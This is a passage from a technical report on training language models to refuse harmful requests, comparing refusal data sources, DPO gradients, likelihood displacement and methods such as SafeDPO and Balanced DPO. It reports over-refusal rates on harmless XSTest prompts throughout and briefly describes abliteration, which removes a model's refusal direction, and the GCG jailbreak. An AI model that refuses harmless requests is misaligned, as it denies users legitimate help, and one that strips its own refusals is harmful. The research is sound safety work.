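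A fixed template takes no compute to generate and contains nothing harmful, but the model may learn to overuse it. The DirectRefusal dataset joins one fixed piece of reasoning to existing refusals of harmful prompts. After training on it, Qwen3-8B refused 37.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%. The fixed wording may not be the only cause, because the dataset consists of refusals, while Lee and colleagues' method also trains on answers to harmless prompts.

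The remaining choices are to have people write the refusals or to take them from a stronger model. The table compares the options for the 3,050 flagged answers in the running example.

| Source of the refusal | What the policy sees | Texts the policy writes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, then rewrite | Request, flagged answer, its own comment | 6,100 | The comment misses the harm |
| Instruction to refuse | Request and instruction | 3,050 | The policy refuses even when the label was wrong |
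| Hint | Request and hint | 3,050 | The policy complies anyway |
| Fixed template | Nothing | 0 | The model repeats it for harmless requests |
| Human writers | Nothing | 0 | The wording is unlike the policy's own |
| Stronger model | Nothing | 0 | The wording is unlike the policy's own |

### Whether the feedback helps

Feedback doubles the amount of text the policy has to write, so it should either improve the refusals or prevent bad pairs. It can't do either if the policy doesn't identify the harm in its own answer.

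Chacón Menke and Phan tested this on four instruction-following models with seven to nine billion parameters. They first used abliteration, which suppresses refusals by removing a single direction from each model's internal activity. The models then answered 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, criticised their own answers and rewrote them.

The two models built on Llama 3.1 improved most. One of them, R1-Llama, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its rewrites contained no harmful content in several of the six harm categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved much less, mainly because their comments often failed to identify the harm. Some comments even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. When Llama-3.1 failed, it had often identified the harm but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content.

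These differences may come more from abliteration than from the models' original abilities. On a test that asks whether everyday actions are morally wrong, abliteration lowered Qwen-2.5's score from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, but Llama-3.1's only from 60.2% to 59.4%. The abliterated Qwen-2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, scoring 82.1% on those about illegal activities. A feedback prompt that offers a list of harms to choose from might therefore work better for such a model than an open question, though Chacón Menke and Phan did not test this.

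The sample was also small, with 15 requests in each harm category. The failures still matter for the loop, because the loop collects feedback on exactly the answers where the policy has just failed to refuse.

Even accurate feedback may add little if the model would have recognised the harm from the request alone. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) collected 445 offensive French sentences that three models had all translated into English, although the researchers wanted them to refuse, and added translations of 482 inoffensive sentences. Each model judged the sentences twice, once with its own translation in view and once from the French alone.

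OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.8% of the offensive cases whether it reflected on the translation or judged the French alone. Reflection helped on the inoffensive sentences, where the model kept 97.8% of the translations instead of 82.9%, which reduced needless refusals from about 82 to about 11. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did better without reflection, and the small Llama-3.2-3B did badly both ways.

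This suggests a different use for feedback in the loop. The developer could drop a flagged answer whenever the policy's comment finds no harm in it. If the policy judged its answers as well as GPT-4o-mini judged its translations, the running example would change as follows:

| Pairs in the first round | Without this filter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| From harmful answers | 2,700 | 2,047 |
| From safe answers flagged by mistake | 350 | 8 |
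| Share from safe answers | 11.5% | 0.4% |

The real gain would probably be smaller, because an answer that misled the labeller is more likely than average to mislead the policy too. The filter also discards 653 useful pairs. At Gemini's detection rate of 36.3%, only 980 pairs from harmful answers would remain. The wording of the prompt also matters, as GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% across seven reflection prompts.

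Liu and colleagues propose self-reflection as a defence that takes few resources at answer time, while the user waits. The model would have to reread every answer, including the harmless ones, and could still miss a quarter or more of the harmful ones. The loop instead needs feedback only during training and only for flagged answers. In Gallego's jailbreak study, training on revisions also worked far better than revising at answer time.

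A model may also be able to improve its text without feedback. In *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed instruction can lead a model to write answers that people would prefer, without specific feedback or even a first answer to improve. They built this effect into preference training and report gains of over 10% across several datasets. Their training method also uses a reference answer constructed from the preference data, so the instruction does not account for the whole gain. They studied preferences in general, and refusals may behave differently.

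A small experiment by Lee and colleagues bears more directly on refusals, because they trained a model on the refusals they collected. They used four instructions to get refusals from Qwen3-0.6B. Two only told the model to refuse, one placed before the harmful prompt and the other after it, and training on the resulting refusals produced similarly safe models. The other two asked the model to evaluate the risks of the prompt or examine the harmful intent behind it, and then refuse. Training on those refusals made the model noticeably less safe. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra task weakened the instruction to refuse. They tried this only on their smallest model, which may be poor at such analysis. The model also analysed the request, rather than an answer it had already given.

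Another of their experiments, however, suggests that an explanation of the harm seems to help most of these models when it stays in the text they learn to produce. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and the training data normally includes this reasoning. When it was removed from the refusals, the eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became less safe, with its safety average rising from 19.1% to 33.7% (higher is less safe). Only Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer. The loop deletes the self-feedback, so the policy can learn from it only through the wording of the refusal.

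If a model can already refuse on request, these results favour using a plain instruction to get the refusals. The better reason to use feedback is that it can expose a wrong label before the model trains on the pair.

### Human-written refusals compared with self-written ones

Human writers can produce accurate, polite refusals that a developer can reuse for any model. Li and colleagues tried human-written refusals for Bilibili's small chat model before settling on refusals the model wrote itself.

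They report that the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. Refusals that the model wrote under a system prompt did not have these effects. They attribute the difference to the human refusals' high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their wording a low probability. Training then had to change the model a great deal to make that wording likely.

This comparison is close to the loop because it uses DPO with the same kind of rejected answer, but Li and colleagues give no figures for it. The one example they publish shows another difference between the two kinds of refusal. In response to a question about how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises and invites another question, without mentioning viruses. The model's own refusal explains the damage viruses cause and suggests ways to protect a computer.

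The human-written text would fit almost any request, including harmless ones, so training on it could cause over-refusal no matter who wrote it. A fairer test would use human refusals that are as specific to the request as the model's own.

### The argument from KL divergence

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that a model's own refusals will change it less. The argument uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For one prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the untrained model gives answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the probability of that answer in the training data. Then

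$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y)\,\ln\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

The value is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is large when the training data often contains answers that the model would rarely give.

Suppose the model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses with reasons 15% of the time and gives a bare refusal 5% of the time. A filter that removes the harmful answers leaves 20% of the outputs. Three quarters of these are refusals with reasons and one quarter are bare refusals. Call this filtered distribution $p^+$, and call the share that passes the filter $\alpha$, here 0.2. For any training data that contains only answers the filter accepts, Lee and colleagues show that

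$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The term $-\ln\alpha$ comes from giving up harmful answers, and it is the same whoever writes the refusals. The other term is zero only if the training data has the same mix of refusals as the model's own filtered output, so that output is the closest safe target.

Sampling it directly can be impractical, because a model that nearly always complies gives few refusals to keep. Lee and colleagues add the instruction to refuse for this reason, but the instruction can change the mix. Three possible sources for the example prompt compare like this:

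| Source of the refusals | With reasons | Bare | KL from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own filtered answers | 75% | 25% | 1.61 |
| The same model, told to refuse | 63% | 37% | 1.64 |
| Another model | 10% | 90% | 2.56 |

Here the instruction adds only 0.03 to the minimum, while the other model adds 0.95. But if the instruction made the model give bare refusals 95% of the time, it would add 1.13, and the other model's refusals would be the closer target. Self-written refusals are therefore the closer target only when the instruction distorts the mix of refusals less than an outside writer would.

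The proof compares the sources on the same prompts with the same filter. It assumes that the untrained model gives every accepted answer a nonzero probability and that the filter is always correct, so a harmful answer that passes the filter counts as part of the ideal target.

Part of the advantage in the full theorem comes from harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues' model answers those without any instruction, so its filtered answers add nothing to the minimum. A developer who trains only on refusals loses that part of the advantage and can rely only on the comparison for harmful prompts.

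Self-feedback adds even more text to the policy's context than a refusal instruction does, so it could distort the mix more. The loop also uses DPO, which widens the gap between two answers. The theorem does not cover this, because it concerns supervised training, which pushes the model towards a target distribution.

Lee and colleagues measured the distortion indirectly, using perplexity, which was 1.55 for Qwen3-1.7B's own training data and 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which a larger model wrote the reasoning. The model was roughly as uncertain about each token of STAR-1 as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. But low perplexity doesn't guarantee a close match to the model's usual output, because a model that repeats one stock refusal also produces text with low perplexity, even if it usually refuses in other words.

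### Tests of who should write the refusals

The experiments of Lee and colleagues use reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering. Safety training often makes such models worse at mathematics and science, so the experiments measure both safety and reasoning. The models learned by supervised fine-tuning on accepted answers only, with no rejected answers. These are the results for two eight-billion-parameter models:

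| Model and training data | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals on harmless XSTest prompts | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 35.1% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| SafeChain (from DeepSeek-R1) | 41.2% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 (from a larger model) | 24.4% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| Its own answers | 9.1% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, untrained | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
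| SafeChain (from DeepSeek-R1) | 44.5% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 (from a larger model) | 21.3% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| Its own answers | 27.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

Qwen3-8B became much safer when trained on its own answers than on either outside dataset, but its reasoning score was no better. The DeepSeek model kept its reasoning ability only when trained on its own answers, though training on STAR-1 made it safer on harmful prompts.

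The datasets differ in other ways besides who wrote them. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples. SafeChain uses the same prompts as Lee and colleagues, but they told their model to refuse, while SafeChain's teacher answered without that instruction. This could explain why SafeChain made Qwen3-8B slightly more harmful. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to filter their training data and to judge the final models, so the models might have merely learned to write responses that Llama Guard 3 rates as safe. That is less likely because the results hardly changed when they filtered with WildGuard instead.

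In a better-controlled test, two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, answered prompts under the refusal instruction and then trained on each other's answers. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points. The DeepSeek model also reasoned worse, but its safety average improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own answers. The exchanged data probably included answers to harmless prompts, so the refusals may not have caused all of the loss in reasoning.

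A model's own refusals also take little time to produce. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B in 3.05 hours, including the time to generate the data. Reinforcement learning with Llama Guard's score as part of the reward took 21.3 hours and produced a worse safety average (37.0% against 29.7%) but a slightly better reasoning score.

Xie and colleagues came closer to separating the wording of a refusal from its content. They asked s1.1-7B, the model they wanted to train, to rewrite the reasoning and answers in three existing safety datasets in its own words. They then trained one copy of the model on the original text and another on the reworded text, with the same settings.

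| Dataset | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, reworded | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 96.3% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Before any safety training, the model gave safe answers 38.3% of the time and scored 57.8% on reasoning. Rewording prevented much, but not all, of the loss in reasoning caused by training on the original text. It also made the model somewhat less safe where it helped reasoning most. With DirectRefusal, rewording lowered the share of safe answers to the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak from 98.8% to 91.2%. For a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, reasoning was 60.1% with rewording and 47.0% without it, while safe answers to jailbreak prompts were 82.0% with rewording and 91.6% without it.

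With 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy also rose with the amount of rewording, from 29.0% when none were reworded to 66.4% when all were. In a separate series, accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 original examples to 16.4% with 600. Both series appear to include a run on 600 original examples, but the results were 29.0% and 16.4%, so single runs may vary widely.

The dataset with the most repetitive text had the largest gain, while STAR-1, whose text was already more varied, gained only 3.4 points. Rewording replaces a fixed template with many different sentences, and this variety alone might protect the model. If so, rewording by another model would work nearly as well.

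The experiments give good reason to use self-written refusals if the aim is to preserve a reasoning model's other abilities, but they do not show that such refusals make a model safer than borrowed ones do. For training on pairs with DPO, the main evidence is the comparison by Li and colleagues, which gives no figures.

### When the model can't yet refuse

All of these methods need a model that can refuse unsafe requests but often doesn't. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. Their models had been through safety training before reasoning training weakened its effect, and the instruction restored the earlier behaviour. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may have no such behaviour to restore. Lee and colleagues expect it would first need refusals from another model, or reinforcement learning with a reward for safety.

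Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each dataset in turn, and the average share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. The ten examples probably revived earlier safety training, because s1.1-7B was made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave safe answers 82.8% of the time. But the resulting models also refused between 48% and 70% of harmless XSTest prompts, while s1.1-7B had refused none before this training.

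A developer can test in advance whether a policy can write its own refusals by giving it a few hundred unsafe prompts that it currently answers harmfully, adding a plain instruction to refuse, and having people read the outputs. If most of the outputs are specific refusals with no harmful content, the policy can supply its own training data. If many comply or contain only a warning, the first round of training needs refusals from another source. The policy can start writing its own once it has learned from those.

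## Training on refusals paired with harmful answers

DPO trains the model to widen the gap in log-probability between the refusal and the harmful answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse more often, and in some experiments it refused less often.

### What one update does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it for a weighted form of DPO. With both of their weights set to 1, it becomes the gradient of ordinary DPO:

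$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)}_{w}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is an answer's implicit reward ($\beta$ times its change in log-probability), and the margin is the refusal's reward minus the harmful answer's reward. The factor $w$ sets how strongly a pair affects the update. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy doesn't yet separate. The second bracket contains two equally weighted terms, one that makes the refusal more probable and one that makes the harmful answer less probable.

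Both pushes act on the same weights, so each one also affects the other answer. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ stand for the two gradients in the second bracket. After one small step on one pair, with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by roughly

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) \approx \eta\beta w\,(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r) \approx \eta\beta w\,(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2)$$

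The product $g_c\cdot g_r$ measures the overlap between the answers. It is positive if a change that makes one answer more probable also makes the other more probable. When the overlap is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$, the refusal becomes less probable.

For example, if $\|g_c\|^2$ is 1, $\|g_r\|^2$ is 4 and the overlap is 1.5, the refusal's log-probability falls by 0.5 and the harmful answer's by 2.5, in units of $\eta\beta w$, so the gap between them widens by 2. In general, the gap widens by $\|g_c-g_r\|^2$, which can't be negative, so a small enough step on one pair reduces that pair's loss whether the refusal's log-probability rises or falls.

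### A falling loss and a less likely refusal

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that the refusal starts with a log-probability of −40 and the harmful answer with −60. The table compares two ways in which training could change them:

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin | Loss | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −60 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Both answers lose | −45 | −95 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
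| The refusal gains | −35 | −85 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

In the second row, the refusal's reward is 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 and the harmful answer's is 0.1 × (−35) = −3.5, so the margin is 3. The loss is almost zero, although the refusal is now about 148 times less likely ($e^5$). The loss is the same in the third row, where the refusal is about 148 times more likely.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so whatever these two lose goes to other answers. The stored refusal already had a tiny probability, because any exact text of that length is improbable ($e^{-40}$ is about 4 in a billion billion). The effect on the model depends on which of the refusal's words became less likely. If the refusal has 40 tokens and the loss is spread evenly, each token becomes about 12% less probable, and the model may simply word its refusals differently. If the whole loss falls on the first word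 instead, a word that had a probability of 90% would drop to 0.6%, and other openings would take its place. "Sorry" would do no harm, but "Sure" would probably begin a harmful answer.

### What the training settings change

In theory, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a margin of 3 requires the gap to widen by 30 units at $\beta$ = 0.1 but only by 10 at $\beta$ = 0.3. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, saw a different pattern when they trained a small add-on to a frozen model to reduce toxic language. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the toxicity score, from about 0.24 to 0.12, but made the text less fluent, with its perplexity under a separate model rising from 10.8 to 13.2. At 0.7, toxicity fell little further and perplexity passed 14. One possible reason is that $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so in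 a short run a larger value can mean more change. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger $\beta$ will change the model less.

Lowering the learning rate shrinks every step but doesn't change the balance between the two pushes, so a refusal that was losing probability will still lose it, only more slowly. Extra epochs, or passes through the pairs, give the policy more chances to separate the difficult ones. For pairs it has already separated, $w$ is small but never zero, so both answers can keep losing probability.

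Adding a supervised term to the loss directly rewards a higher probability for the refusal. The loss becomes $L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the total in the example above starts at 4.693. It falls to 4.549 if both answers lose probability and to 3.549 if the refusal gains probability, so the better outcome now has the lower loss. However, the worse outcome still lowers the loss from its starting value unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.13.

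### Likelihood displacement

Several research groups had noticed that preferred answers often lose probability during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and investigated where the probability goes. The paper defines it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

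Their simplest experiment used one prompt and answers of one token. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first trained the model on the preferred token with supervised learning and then ran DPO on a single pair. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
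|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

In the first row, the fall did no harm because the model still agreed, but with other spellings. In the harmful cases, the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

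This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of the hidden vector and that token's own vector. DPO on a one-token pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two token vectors have in common, and the remainder can point in an unexpected direction.

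A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" (1, 0), where the first number is negative for disagreement and positive for agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. This reduces the loss by making "No" more probable relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" 2.7 times as probable relative to "No".

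For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure that they call the CHES score, short for centered hidden embedding similarity. If $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred answer and $H_r$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This has the same form as the earlier condition for a refusal to lose probability, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can move each hidden vector freely, so the researchers tested the score in practice. They sorted two general preference datasets by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. On the UltraFeedback dataset, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other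 did not predict these changes.

In pairs with a high score, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. This is a concern for the loop, where the preferred answer may be a short refusal and the rejected one a page of harmful instructions. A developer can compute the score in a single pass over the data, without training anything.

### When training on refusals makes a model comply

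Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models that already refused most unsafe prompts, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. If both answers had the same label, a general reward model chose the preferred one.

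DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals of the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No pair had a harmful answer as the preferred response, and the data had no helpful answers to harmless requests that could have made the models more likely to comply.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO makes one refusal in such a pair less probable, even though it shares most of its features with the other. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers. Choosing the preferred answer at random in ties gave similar results, so the reward model's preference for some refusals over others was not the cause.

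They compared three remedies:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates above their starting values. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rates fell again.
- Adding a supervised term prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did.
- Training on answers that other models had written and people had labelled caused no displacement, and the preferred answers became more probable.

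The loop avoids much of this problem because it skips answers labelled safe and builds most pairs from one refusal and one harmful answer. Such mixed pairs tended to have the lower scores in this experiment. The other pairs come mainly from false flags. If one of the running example's 350 falsely flagged answers was already a refusal, it and its rewrite form a pair of two refusals. These results suggest that training on such a pair can weaken refusals in general, as well as teach the policy to prefer one wording.

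At most 11.5% of the example's pairs could be of this kind, compared with over 70% in the experiment, and nobody has established how many it takes to do damage. These pairs are easy to remove. The developer can run the refusal check used for rewrites on the flagged answer too, and drop the pair if both texts refuse. Checking the rewrite for harm removes pairs in which both answers comply, except when the labeller misses a harmful rewrite.

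### Changes to the loss

Later methods change the balance between the two pushes or the point where they weaken. Dual-objective optimization, a 2025 method summarised by Zhao and colleagues, splits the DPO objective into training for robust refusals and unlearning harmful knowledge. Because refusals have their own objective, making the harmful answer less likely no longer counts as progress on refusing.

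Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from ordinary preference data, in which people often preferred a harmful answer because it was more helpful. Each answer also has a safety label. If the preferred answer is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair as it is. If only the rejected answer is safe, SafeDPO swaps the two, and if both are unsafe it discards the pair. It can also subtract a constant $\Delta$ from the margin of every pair that has one safe and one unsafe answer, which makes the loss

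$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)-\Delta\big)$$

In the worked example, where the margin was 3, setting $\Delta$ to 5 raises the loss from 0.049 to 2.127 and $w$ from 0.047 to 0.881. Training therefore keeps pushing on a pair that ordinary DPO would barely push on any more. The balance between the pushes on the refusal and the harmful answer stays the same, so a refusal that was losing probability would keep losing it. Because the method relies on the labels, a falsely flagged answer would also get the extra push.

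Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal policy under their objective gives unsafe answers zero probability, and that $\Delta$ does not change this policy. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability for every prompt. In practice, values of $\Delta$ from 0 to 20 all produced a high share of safe answers, while a value of 50 made the model less helpful.

Their experiments are useful evidence about the pairs themselves. They trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and tested it on the 200 unsafe and 250 harmless prompts in XSTest:

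| Training | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs that prefer an unsafe answer | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row shows that removing bad pairs achieved little. SafeDPO reverses many of those pairs, so that a safe answer is preferred to a more helpful but harmful one. This seems to account for most of its gain, because the model was already much safer with $\Delta$ at 0. The loop builds the same kind of pair. SafeDPO also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Human raters scored its answers 0.943 for safety, up from 0.43 before preference training, but only 0.499 for helpfulness, down from 0.868. GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods, possibly because it counted safety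 as part of helpfulness.

Zhao and colleagues designed their own method, Balanced DPO, for a different problem, which is that a request can reduce the model's uncertainty about one answer more than about the other. They measured this reduction as mutual information, the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the request minus its uncertainty with it. For unsafe requests, it was usually higher for the safe answer. They then split 20,000 pairs into two halves according to how much the values for the two answers differed, and trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on each half. Training on the more unequal half produced larger margins but less safe models. For Mistral, the difference in safety was 1.28 percentage points on StrongReject, a set of plain harmful requests, and 4 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

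Balanced DPO multiplies the two rewards by separate weights, with the smaller weight on the answer that has more mutual information. If the refusal's mutual information is 2 and the harmful answer's is 1, the recommended setting gives them weights of 0.52 and 1.48. Another factor restores the overall strength of the update to that of ordinary DPO. For Qwen2-7B, the share of safe answers on StrongReject was 84.0% with DPO, 85.3% with the weights alone, 86.6% with the factor alone and 92.0% with both.

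These weights should make likelihood displacement more likely. With the example values, a refusal starts to lose probability when the overlap exceeds $0.35\|g_c\|^2$, compared with $\|g_c\|^2$ in ordinary DPO. The method still gave the best safety results in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Either displacement was mostly benign on their data, or the gain from balancing outweighed the harm.

The next table gives the share of safe answers, first on StrongReject and then under GCG, an attack that adds a machine-generated string to a harmful request.

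| Training | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5%, 97.4% | 47.1%, 77.0% | 67.5%, 75.4% |
| DPO | 84.0%, 93.5% | 70.3%, 65.3% | 78.9%, 90.5% |
| SafeDPO | 86.5%, 90.9% | 72.2%, 46.7% | 80.5%, 79.2% |
| Balanced DPO | 92.0%, 98.6% | 73.5%, 81.8% | 85.6%, 90.9% |

In this comparison, every pair for an unsafe request already had a safe answer marked as preferred over an unsafe one, as pairs in the loop should. SafeDPO's swaps therefore changed little, so the difference between SafeDPO and DPO roughly shows what $\Delta$ alone adds. Compared with DPO, SafeDPO made all three models about two points safer on plain requests but less safe under GCG. Another method in the study, CPO, includes a supervised term, and it cut Vicuna's share of safe answers under GCG to 16.8%. CPO also drops the reference model, so the supervised term may not be the cause, but the result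 shows that including such a term doesn't guarantee safety.

Balanced DPO needs only a little more computing time than DPO, 1.9 hours compared with 1.5. Some of its safety gains may reflect over-refusal, since Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest and left out the safe prompts that test for it.

### Supervised training before DPO

A developer can also train the policy on the refusals alone before starting DPO. Arif and colleagues did this with a "safety patch" of 50 trainable vectors placed before every request, while keeping the model's weights frozen. They first trained the patch to imitate a safer teacher model's refusals, then used DPO to train it to prefer those refusals to the original model's harmful answers. They kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3 labelled the refusal safe and the other answer unsafe.

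In the experiment on toxic language, supervised training alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to its original level. DPO alone reduced toxicity but greatly increased perplexity, a sign that the text had degenerated. Using both steps produced fairly fluent text with low toxicity. After the supervised step, the patched model ranked the two answers in a pair correctly only about half the time, so imitating good answers had apparently taught it little about which answers to avoid. Its ranking improved only once DPO began.

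On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, the patch lowered the attack success rate from between 68% and 70% to 0% for all three models tested. These results need some caution:

- Llama Guard 3 both selected the pairs and judged the final answers.
- The patched models and their teachers have identical perplexities to four decimal places, although the published examples differ slightly in wording, so some of the figures may be copies.
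- HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so this test could not detect over-refusal.

The patch also has only about 0.003% as many parameters as the policy for Llama-2-7B, and it was trained on refusals from another model. The results therefore support doing both steps more strongly than they support expecting the same gains. Doing supervised training first doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either, since Razin and colleagues included that step in their one-token experiments and still saw displacement.

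### Perfect training figures and unchanged answers

The Brazilian-Portuguese project described in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* had the opposite problem to displacement. Its researchers tried DPO three times, first with pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, then with pairs of a good refusal and the model's own harmful answer, and finally with about 28,400 pairs from other sources. None of these attempts stopped the model from complying with harmful requests.

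The second attempt is the closest to the loop. It used the first generation of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and had two runs:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Updates | Refusal's average reward | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Held-out prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 2 | 24 | about 0 | about 0.006 | 56% | No effect reported |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 153 | +0.85 | 1.03 | about 100% | 0 of 16 |

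A reward of 0.85 at this $\beta$ means the log-probability of a typical refusal rose by 8.5, making the refusal about 4,900 times as probable. The harmful answer became about one-sixth as probable. Likelihood displacement therefore can't explain the failure.

The researchers trace the problem to how DPO scores an answer. It adds up the log-probability of each token in the stored refusal, given the correct preceding tokens. When a user asks a question, the model has no stored refusal to follow and must choose the first word itself. If it nearly always begins by complying, making the refusal several thousand times more likely may not be enough to change its answer. A first word with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would rise only to about 5%, even if it received the whole increase. The increase could also go to later words, such as those after "I can't", which the model never reaches if it starts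 by complying. The researchers conclude that a model can fit a small dataset perfectly without overcoming a strong habit of compliance.

However, the training figures were weaker than they look. The researchers call a margin of 1.0 perfect, but a margin has no upper limit, and 1.03 corresponds to a loss of about 0.31, compared with 0.049 in the worked example. A pair counts as correctly ranked even if the refusal's reward is only slightly higher than the harmful answer's. The learning rate was also a third to a fifth of what Zhao and colleagues used for their larger models. Training for longer or at a higher rate might have changed the answers, so the result is better evidence against trusting training figures than against DPO.

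The researchers trained the second-generation model with supervised learning on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless or sensitive requests, and 1,700 general examples. It then refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful prompts, up from between 1% and 3%, and it also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. An earlier version with only 10.6% general data had refused half of a smaller set of 34 harmless prompts.

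To study the mix separately, they varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. That rise is two prompts out of 34, so it could be chance. Refusals of harmful prompts stayed at 100% until the share passed 30%, then varied between 87.5% and 93.8%, but there were only 16 harmful prompts.

### What to check during training

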